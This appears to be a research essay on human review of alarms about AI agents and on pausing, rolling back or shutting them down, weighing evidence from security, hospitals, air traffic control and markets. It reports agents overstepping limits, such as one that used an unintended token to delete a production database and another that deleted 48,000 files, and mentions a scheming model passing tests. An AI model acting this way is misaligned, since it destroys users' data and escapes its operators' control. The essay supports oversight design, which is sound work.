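A person who answers an alarm can dismiss it even when the detector is right, as OpenAI's on-call staff did on June 27. Similarly, in 2013 a new $1.6 million malware detector at the US retailer Target raised an alarm about software that attackers had installed to steal customers' card data. A security team in Bangalore passed the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action. The detector could have deleted the file automatically, but Target's staff had switched that function off. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) recount the case in *99% False Positives* and add that most security teams avoid automatic responses because frequent false alarms have made them distrust their tools.

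Few studies have examined how people respond to alarms about AI agents. The closest evidence comes from security teams, hospitals and air traffic control, and from a few recent experiments in which people checked an agent's work.

### What security analysts count as a false alarm

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven security operations centres, which watch organisations' networks for attacks. In the survey, 14 people agreed that their tools often raised false alarms and two disagreed. The 99% in the paper's title is one lead analyst's estimate. The interviews suggested that most of these alarms were what analysts call benign triggers. In a benign trigger, the detector correctly finds the condition it was built to find, but the condition has a legitimate cause. For example, one customer sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table", and every sale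 set off an alarm because attackers use a database command of the same name to delete data.

The session of 30 calls after the trade fair would be a benign trigger for an anomaly detector, and a reviewer would have to know about the trade fair to dismiss the alarm. The analysts gave similar examples from their own work. One had been misled when a customer's network went quiet on Fridays because the customer kept a different working week. Another team investigated a surge of traffic and found that it came from a new security tool nobody had told them about.

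Several analysts interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues complained about tools that don't show why they raised an alarm. One said he couldn't have "high respect" for such alarms. Another said that without the data that set off an alarm, analysts could not confirm whether anything bad had happened. The researchers report that this uncertainty leads to inaction. The interviews show what analysts think of unexplained alarms, but not how well they handle them. Most of the centres were in the UK, and the researchers recruited participants through senior managers.

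Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave 12 analysts at one European security operations centre six real cases from its own records, along with their usual tools and 30 minutes. The analysts had to decide whether each alarm was true or false and explain why. They got 60 of the 72 decisions right (83%). Four of the six cases were false alarms, so dismissing every alarm would have scored 67%, but the analysts were also right in 19 of the 24 decisions about true alarms.

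Analysts correctly explained only 22 of their 60 correct decisions. In a case involving software developers' network traffic, 11 analysts correctly dismissed the alarm, but only one could say why it was false. Some told the researchers that the traffic just felt normal. Many complained of missing information, although nearly all of it was in the logs or the centre's equipment database.

The study's results are fairly encouraging for unexplained flags, since people can often make the right decision without knowing the cause. However, the analysts were judging familiar systems, and someone reviewing a new kind of agent would have less experience to draw on. The sample is also small, and the correct answers are open to dispute. The study scores a routine Windows connection check as a false alarm, but a footnote calls the same case a true alarm because that machine should never have produced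 such traffic.

### Do false alarms slow people down?

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond more slowly, or not at all, after many alarms that needed no response. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues looked for it in a children's hospital in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015). They filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours and reviewed 5,070 alarms. Among alarms about a patient's condition, 87% in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward required no action. These alarms were also close to unexplained flags, because most sent the nurse's phone a message with only the room number and the word "monitor".

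The researchers measured how long nurses outside the room took to check on the patient after a potentially critical type of alarm. They compared this time with how many alarms needing no action the same patient had set off in the previous two hours.

| Earlier alarms needing no action | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: 90% answered within |
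|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
| 30 to 79 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 32.0 min | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

In intensive care, responses became slower throughout. On the ward, the median hardly changed, but the slowest responses became much slower. The ward pattern may be more worrying for a safety system, because it would not show up in an average.

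The study does not establish that the earlier alarms caused the delays. It was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the patients were. A nurse who had already checked a patient several times may also have had good reason to think the next alarm could wait. Bonafide and colleagues also suspected that nurses answer a patient's alarms faster after one that required a rescue, but such alarms were too rare to test this.

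*Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and Holmes, 2017) found that the mean response time was over 10 minutes and that less than 1% of alarms required action. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that response times depended on how severe the patient's condition was, how many patients each nurse had, how long the nurse had already worked, and fatigue. This suggests that nurses partly make up for an uninformative alarm with what they know about the patient.

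Research on air traffic control indicates that false alarms don't always dull people's responses. A conflict alert warns a controller that two aircraft may come too close together. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar records for 497 of these alerts at five facilities, 47% of which were false. They found no sign that controllers at facilities with more false alerts missed more true ones or answered them later, as a "cry wolf" effect would predict. They also found no link between false alerts and aircraft actually coming too close. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

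An earlier laboratory experiment, reported in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), had the opposite result. Student pilots did a task similar to flying while an alert helped them watch for other aircraft. As false alerts became more common, the students complied with alerts less often and performed better on the flying task. Controllers may have avoided this effect because watching aircraft is their main job, so the alert only adds to what they can already see. The students had to divert attention from another task to check each alert, which is probably closer to overseeing several agents.

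Alerts at the five facilities were also fairly reliable, since about half were true. False and nuisance alerts can be much more common elsewhere. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 91% of low-altitude warnings for aircraft en route were a nuisance. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts classed 313 of 315 conflict alerts from a West African system as false. The 2009 result is weak evidence about how people would respond to rates this high, which are closer to what an agent monitor would produce if misconduct were rare.

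### Whether an explanation improves the decision

An obvious remedy for unexplained alarms is to attach a reason to each one. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested this with 167 professional security analysts. Each analyst classified 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked without help. Another saw an AI agent's verdict on each email and could read a short rationale. A third received the emails sorted by the agent, with likely attacks first, but did not know an agent was involved.

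The agent had classified every email correctly, so Bono created some wrong verdicts. When he labelled an attack harmless, he added a plausible rationale of the kind the agent gives for real messages. Analysts who saw these verdicts missed 46% of the attacks, compared with 17% for analysts working alone. Correct verdicts helped analysts recognise harmless emails. Analysts who saw the agent's correct verdict judged these emails harmless 86% of the time, compared with 65% for those working alone.

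When the agent wrongly called a harmless email malicious, analysts who saw its verdict made the same mistake 54% of the time, and analysts who didn't see it 48%. The difference was not statistically significant, and Bono concludes that analysts do not simply approve the agent's malicious verdicts. But each analyst saw only one such email, so each group made only about 50 of these judgements. By a rough calculation, the true effect of seeing the verdict could be anything from 13 percentage points fewer errors to 25 more.

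The trial cannot separate the effect of the rationale from that of the verdict, because analysts received both together. It suggests, however, that explanations contributed less than sorting. When the agent was accurate and analysts reviewed only the emails it flagged, they found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as analysts working alone. Bono attributes 83% of this gain to not having to review the other emails, and 17% to the verdicts and explanations. Microsoft was testing its own product, but the finding about missed attacks is unfavourable to it. Bono's response is to stop showing analysts the emails that the agent classifies as harmless. To help people catch attacks the agent misses, a company could instead show them a sample of those emails without the verdict.

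Explanations of an agent's own work have had similarly mixed results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first study, one participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, although the browser showed only two. On a task comparing aquarium ticket prices, the person and agent together got the wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts.

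The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy improved by only 0.18, which the researchers do not consider meaningful. With the display, participants who missed an error were also more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. These estimates are imprecise because there were so few participants. Still, participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and a clearer account of the process could easily strengthen that impression.

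Reviewers may not notice when they lack the evidence they need. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents that wrote code. Their confidence hardly changed between tasks, even though the share of defects they found varied widely. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never made the one check that would have exposed a hidden defect. Visible failures could prompt them to look more closely, though the effect did not always last. An alarm without a reason might be useful in the same way.

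An explanation is probably more useful if it points to something the reviewer can verify. In the study by Moosmann and colleagues, the alarm that analysts explained best came from a routine scan for security weaknesses. All 12 correctly dismissed it, and eight gave the right reason, which they could confirm by looking up the scanner in the equipment database.

### Finding the cause afterwards

When reviewers can't explain an alarm at the time, finding the cause later from the logs is difficult. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues) presents Who&When, a collection of 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step, or 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before they discussed them.

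Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, look for the same agents and steps in three ways. The table averages its accuracy over two kinds of system, with and without access to the task's correct answer.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Read the whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Judge one step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeatedly choose the half with the error | 40.5% | 13.6% |

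The study's headline figures, 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, come from different methods. The best method for naming the agent did worse than chance at finding the step, and the best method for finding the step did only slightly better than chance. Accuracy fell in longer logs, and for runs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step.

An investigator may not need to know the exact step where the error occurred. In the only hand-designed system, the model came within five steps of the error in 43% of cases when it read the whole log. All three methods also correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures in that system, so they may be more useful for finding a recurring weakness than for explaining a single alarm.

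Choosing the agent from the whole log, then examining only that agent's steps, raised step accuracy on the hand-designed system from 7.9% to 12.3%. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, reached 13.8% by judging one step at a time. Current models would probably do better. *TrajAD* later located just over half of the errors in its own test, but those errors were artificial, so the figures are not comparable. Replay, as in Shah's method, is an alternative to reading the log.

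A method could score perfectly on Who&When without explaining why an agent acted as it did. The benchmark defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. If an expense agent pays a forged invoice, the decisive error might be approving it. The agent might have done so because the forgery was convincing, because an email contained planted instructions, or because training had rewarded it for closing claims quickly. Each cause needs a different repair, but the decisive error would be the same.

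### From wards and control rooms to agents

The volume of alarms is one reason to be careful in applying these findings to agents. In the 2015 hospital study, each filmed room produced about 24 alarms an hour. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, collected 115 million alerts from one security centre over four years, or about 79,000 a day. The company with a million daily agent sessions would have about 10,000 flags a day at a false-positive rate of 1%. Reviewing them would take about 100 people working eight-hour shifts at five minutes per flag, the pace that Moosmann and colleagues set. It would take about 570 people at the 27 minutes per case that the Who&When experts needed. In practice, a program would have to select which flags people see, and their skill in handling alarms would matter only for those.

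Agents also act faster than people can respond. On the hospital ward, the median response took 9.8 minutes. An agent that made a tool call every five seconds would make about 118 calls in that time, and one call is enough to send a payment.

Reviewers of agents also often have less independent information. A nurse can look at the patient and a controller can watch the radar, but someone reviewing an agent may have little besides its log, which includes text the agent wrote. Security analysts are the closest comparison, because they also reconstruct events from logs and face adversaries who try to look normal. Their experience supports giving reviewers context they can check, such as the agent's task, its permissions and recent changes to its tools. It is much weaker evidence of how quickly or accurately people would review agents, especially because a new model version can make a reviewer's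 sense of normal behaviour out of date. If an agent can do serious harm within seconds, any reviewer will be too late unless a program can stop the agent first.

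## Stopping an agent on an unexplained flag

An operator who receives a flag usually has to act before anyone knows whether it is correct. The operator can shut the agent down, but less drastic steps require less evidence because they do less damage if the agent turns out to be harmless.

### From closer logging to a full shutdown

The table lists seven forms of containment, roughly in order of cost. The times and costs are typical values, not measurements, and depend on how the operator built the system.

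| Step | How fast it acts | Cost if the agent was harmless | Can the operator undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer logging | At once, but prevents no harm by itself | Storage, and some loss of privacy for users | Yes |
| Human approval for the next step | Holds the next action at once, then waits for an answer | Delay and a reviewer's time | Yes |
| Pause | Before the next tool call | Delay, and perhaps a missed deadline | Usually, if the system saves the agent's state |
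| Rollback to an earlier state | Seconds to hours | Good work done since that state | Only if the system also saved the later state |
| Withdrawal of credentials | Seconds to minutes | Failures in other programs that share them | Yes, by issuing new ones |
| Shutdown of one agent | Seconds | Its unfinished work | Partly, since a new copy may lack its working memory |
| Shutdown of all agents | Seconds with a central control, otherwise up to days | All the work the agents do | Slowly |

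Operators often need to combine these measures. Pausing an agent leaves its passwords and access tokens valid, so another agent or an attacker could still use copies of them. Operators can withdraw only the credentials they know about. They should save the agent's state before a shutdown, because replay methods such as Shah's can't identify the agent's decisive step without it.

In IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*, Jared Phipps of JetStream Security compares a full shutdown to closing an assembly plant because one machine has a fault. He adds that a rogue agent is more often stuck in a loop than carrying out an attack. Phipps has a commercial interest here, since his company sells a system for isolating and restarting single agents, but his comparison is reasonable unless the agents share a fault or work together, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

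### Undoing what an agent has done

*TrajAD* is designed to pause the agent and roll it back. The detector checks the trajectory at regular intervals. If it finds an anomaly at step t, the system halts the agent before step t + 1, restores the state from just before the first wrong step and lets the agent try again. The agent doesn't have to repeat the whole task, and nobody has to work out why it went wrong.

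Restoring an earlier state and retrying depends on finding the step where the error occurred. The main version of the detector found it in just over half of cases, and a version trained on 50,000 examples instead of about 60,000 found it in 61%. If the detector picks a later step, the restored state still contains the error, and if it picks an earlier one, the agent loses good work. The published experiments measure detection and location, but not how often a retried run succeeds. The same model may well repeat the mistake when put in the same situation.

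Rollback also restores only what the operator controls. Suppose the expense agent pays a forged invoice at step 8 and the system returns the agent to step 7. The forger still has the money, and the agent might pay the invoice again because its restored record no longer shows the payment. The company can ask the bank to recall the money, but this is a new action and may not succeed. An email is even harder to take back once someone has read it.

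An operator can make rollback more useful by delaying outside actions. If the company holds every payment for an hour, it can cancel any payment that the detector flags within that hour. This also delays every legitimate payment by an hour.

### When a stop is worth its cost

Whether to stop depends on four quantities:

- p is the probability that the flagged agent will do harm if it continues. If all flags are equally reliable, p is the detector's precision.
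- L is the loss if the agent does harm.
- f is the share of that loss that stopping now would prevent.
- C is the cost of stopping a harmless agent.

If the operator lets the agent continue, the expected loss is pL. If the operator stops it, the expected loss is (1 - p)C + p(1 - f)L, because a wrong stop costs C and a correct one still leaves part of the harm. Stopping is better when

(1 - p)C + p(1 - f)L < pL

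which simplifies to

p > C / (C + fL)

Suppose L is $1,000,000 and f is 0.8. If a pause costs $200, the minimum probability is 200/800,200, or 0.025%. If shutting down the whole fleet costs $500,000, it is 500,000/1,300,000, or 38%. The detector in the earlier example had a precision of about 0.09%, so its flags would justify the pause but not the shutdown.

The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

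| Step | Cost if wrong (C) | Loss (L) | Share prevented (f) | Stop if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | $200 | $1 million | 0.8 | 0.025% |
| Pause, with most of the harm already done | $200 | $1 million | 0.1 | 0.2% |
| Pause, with less at stake | $200 | $10,000 | 0.8 | 2.4% |
| Shutdown of all agents | $500,000 | $1 million | 0.8 | 38% |
| Shutdown of all agents, with far more at stake | $500,000 | $1 billion | 0.8 | 0.06% |

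With a precision of 0.09%, the company should shut down the fleet in the last case but should not pause an agent in the second or third. L should be the average loss over the bad sessions that the detector catches, because otherwise anyone could use the last row to defend a shutdown at almost any flag by imagining a large enough disaster. In the earlier example, the company had 10 bad sessions a day. At $1 million each, they would cost it $3.65 billion a year, so a realistic average must be far lower for almost any company. The $200 pause is worthwhile at this precision only if the average is above about $278,000.

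The formula also assumes that the only loss from a correct stop is the harm it fails to prevent. But a fleet shutdown interrupts the harmless agents even when the flag is correct. If the operator incurs C whether or not the flag is correct, the minimum probability becomes C/(fL). This barely changes the minimum for the pause but raises it for the shutdown from 38% to 62.5%.

Operators will rarely know L and f when a flag arrives. IT Brew cites a survey by WanAware, a monitoring company, in which nine in ten IT leaders said they could find rogue agents but only 26% thought they could measure the effects within minutes. Operators can make rough estimates for each tool in advance, since an agent that can only read files risks less than one that can send payments.

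A pause also gives the company time to improve p. If a second check with independent errors raised precision to 7.5%, as in the earlier calculation, the company could justify any step that cost less than about $65,000. It might then withdraw the agent's credentials or shut it down, but shutting down the whole fleet would still be too expensive.

### The cost of many stops

The formula covers each flag separately, but a company pays for every stop. About 10,000 flags a day at $200 each cost $2 million. Under the original assumptions, stopping the agent on every flag is still worthwhile, because the nine correct stops would prevent $7.2 million in losses.

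However, a pause costs $200 only if someone ends it promptly. Suppose the company has 20 reviewers who each spend five minutes on a flag. They can clear 1,920 flags in an eight-hour day, so the backlog grows by about 8,100 paused sessions a day. The average cost of a pause rises as people wait for their work, and once it passes $720, pausing at every flag does more harm than good. The company would have to raise its detection threshold or have a program release most of the sessions.

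False flags can also arrive all at once. A new set of tools could raise a detector's false-positive rate to 66%, as in the test by Abbasi and colleagues. A company that paused every flagged agent after such a change would stop about two-thirds of its fleet without anyone having decided to. An attacker who knew what set off the detector could cause the same shutdown on purpose. The company could limit automatic pauses to, say, 1,000 an hour and call a person when the number of pauses reaches that limit. But a coordinated attack by many agents would reach it too, so that person would have to work out quickly whether the flags were false or the agents were attacking.

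The harm done by a stop also depends on what the agent is doing. If a pause falls between making a payment and recording it, someone may pay the supplier again. The Alignment Research Center suggests that if a detector flags a model turning on its operators, they can shut it down and retrain it on the flagged case. It warns that this may not be enough in some high-stakes situations, because even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe. It gives no example, but an agent that balances supply and demand on a power grid would be one. If stopping such an agent did as much harm as the agent itself might do, the minimum probability with f at 0.8 would be 56%.

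Operators can make a stop less disruptive by preparing for it. A simpler program or a human crew could take over the grid, and the expense agent could finish recording a payment before it halts. However, the agent may do more harm while operators wait for a safe moment to stop it.

### How much time there is

In 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The Australian Computer Society's *Gone in 9 seconds* gives the account of the company's founder, Jeremy Crane. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a mismatch in its login details. It found an access token meant for something else and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. Crane says this took nine seconds. According to *AI agents behaving badly*, from the accountants'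 institute ICAEW, he was monitoring the agent at the time and could do nothing.

Railway employee Abdelwahab gives the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It doesn't confirm the nine seconds, but it shows that the speed of a human response hardly mattered. The agent sent one valid request, and Railway's API carried it out immediately, with no way to undo it. A monitor that read the log after each call would have been too late even if it had responded within a second. The operator needed either a check before the call or a delay before the API carried it out.

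Railway already had such a delay on its website, where customers could reverse the same kind of deletion for 48 hours. It has since extended the delay to requests from programs. It also recovered PocketOS's data, although the deletion had made the backups look unavailable. Neither account mentions an anomaly detector, so the case shows how little time a detector might have but not whether one would have flagged the request.

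Other destructive actions leave slightly more time. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. If it deleted them at a steady rate, stopping it after 10 seconds would have saved about 90% of the files, and after a minute about 40%. These percentages are values of f, which falls as the response slows.

| Response | Time | Files saved | PocketOS database |
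|---|---|---|---|
| *Trajectory Guard*, holding each call until it has a score | 0.03 seconds | Nearly all | Saved |
| OpenAI's central stop system, if someone decides at once | Up to 35 seconds | At least 65% | Lost |
| A person, at the median speed on the hospital ward | 9.8 minutes | None | Lost |

The table assumes that the detector flags the first destructive call, so it shows the best case for each response. Even then, a person who had to approve the stop would have acted too late in both incidents.

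A person who has to approve the action itself would still be in time to stop it, because the agent waits for the answer. But people may approve dangerous actions, particularly when requests are frequent enough to cause alarm fatigue. In Anthropic's study, testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands.

It therefore makes sense for a program to pause the agent and for a person to decide what happens next. The program can act on weak evidence because a pause causes little disruption and is easy to reverse. It should not be able to shut down the fleet on the same evidence. The operator also has to decide what happens if nobody responds. Extending the pause is usually safer for an agent that files expenses, but it may not be for one that runs a power grid.

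### Official guidance

Computer security teams have long had to contain incidents they did not yet understand. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3, 2025), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, treats containment and the search for a root cause as separate activities. It suggests that organisations consider letting security tools contain some incidents automatically, for example by moving a compromised machine to an isolated network. It also recommends that staff be able to choose containment measures manually, and notes that they can do this faster if the organisation has set the criteria beforehand.

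NIST's examples of automatic containment involve malware or an already compromised machine, which is stronger evidence than an unexplained flag. NIST notes that anomalies can have harmless causes and recommends a preliminary review to verify that an incident has occurred. For major steps, such as shutting down a critical service, it says the decision may belong to the organisation's leaders. This fits an automatic pause followed by a human decision, although NIST wrote the guidance for security incidents in general, not for AI agents.

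NIST also discusses letting an attacker continue in an isolated environment to gather evidence. It warns that the delay can be dangerous because the attacker may gain further access or reach other systems. An operator who lets a flagged agent continue to learn why it is acting strangely runs the same risk.

In the EU, the AI Act will require some operators to stop a system even if they don't know the cause of the problem. The European Commission's *Article 26* applies to deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk AI system. If they have "reason to consider" that using it as instructed may create a risk of the kind the Act defines, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. It is unclear whether a single flag with a precision of 0.09% would count as a reason.

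The European Commission's *Article 14* requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". An emergency stop that left payments half-recorded might not meet this requirement.

These obligations do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postponed them, came into force on July 27, 2026, days before the original August 2 deadline. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, lists the new dates as December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028. The earlier date covers stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The later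 date covers systems built into products that already have their own safety laws. An agent that screens job applicants would probably fall under the earlier date, while an ordinary expense agent might not count as high-risk.

### What stock markets show

Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall sharply, without first establishing why. US exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. After the shorter halts, trading restarts whether or not anyone has found the cause.

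These halts occurred on four days in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. That is moderately reassuring, although the exchanges were assessing their own rules and nobody can observe how the market would have behaved without the halts.

China's experience was much worse. In January 2016, it introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and an end to trading for the day after a 7% fall. The market reached both limits on the first day and again three days later, when trading lasted less than half an hour. The authorities then suspended the system. One explanation is the "magnet effect", in which investors who expect a halt sell early to avoid being trapped, which pushes prices towards the limit. It is hard to know how far prices would have fallen without the system.

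Halts in individual securities can also disrupt the rest of the market. On August 24, 2015, US exchanges halted individual shares and funds almost 1,300 times. Some funds traded far below the value of the shares they held, partly because traders could not price a fund properly while some of its holdings were halted. A company could cause a similar problem by pausing the agent that checks invoices while the agent that pays them keeps running.

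The comparison with agents is limited because market-wide halts are rare. The US had them on only five days between 1988 and 2020, whereas the detector in the example raises about 10,000 flags a day. Circuit breakers show that a short, predictable stop can be acceptable without an explanation, but they are poor evidence for stopping agents thousands of times a day.

### Restarting before the cause is known

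One view is that an operator should find the cause before restarting an agent. NIST recommends that organisations fix the root causes of an incident before returning a system to production. OpenAI's experience in July supports this view. Its repairs to its package service left the agents' motives unexplained, and agents were back on the internet within two days.

Tests are also less informative when nobody knows what to test for. If an expense agent misbehaves only when an invoice contains a certain planted instruction, it could pass 1,000 tests that don't include that instruction. A scheming model might behave well in everything it recognised as a test.

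The opposing view is that tests and tighter limits can be enough, because the cause may be impossible to find. Ariel Assaraf, who runs the monitoring company Coralogix, told IT Brew that people often don't know why agents did something. The two investigations of the Hugging Face attack did not agree on a motive. Most flags are also false, so there is often no misconduct to explain. A company that insisted on finding a cause of misconduct would never release the 10,000 harmless sessions that its detector paused. To release a session, a reviewer only needs good evidence that it is harmless, such as confirmation that the sales team has just returned from a trade fair.

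Developers can also retrain the model, as the Alignment Research Center suggests. They need to know what the model should have done in the flagged case, but not why it did something else. The center acknowledges that in some flagged cases, nobody may be able to tell what the model should have done. The model might also learn to avoid only the particular behaviour that the detector caught.

Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "cause". At PocketOS, one cause was a weakness in the system. A stored token gave access to everything in the account, and deletion took effect at once. Another cause was whatever led the model to treat deletion as a solution. NIST's advice covers system weaknesses, which an operator can usually find and should repair before restarting. Railway's 48-hour delay protects its customers whatever the agent's reasons.

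An operator needs to understand the model's behaviour before restarting the agent if another failure would still be unacceptable under the new limits. Suppose the expense company estimates a 10% chance that a restarted agent will misbehave again. If the agent could still lose $1 million, the expected loss would be $100,000, and restarting it would be reckless. If the company limits the agent to $5,000 in total, the expected loss is at most $500, which may be less than the value of the agent's work.

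This calculation assumes that the limits hold. Crane says that PocketOS had given its agent explicit safety rules, and that the agent broke them and found a token nobody had meant it to use. An operator should therefore test the limits as well as the agent. Before OpenAI resumed training in October, it had agents try to break out of its research environments. It found several faults that it could repair without knowing why an agent might exploit them.

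The operator can also restart the agent in stages. The expense agent might at first need approval for every payment, then only for those above $500. NIST recommends monitoring restored systems to check that the repairs are adequate, but early success is weak evidence when misconduct is rare. After 300 sessions without misconduct, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.
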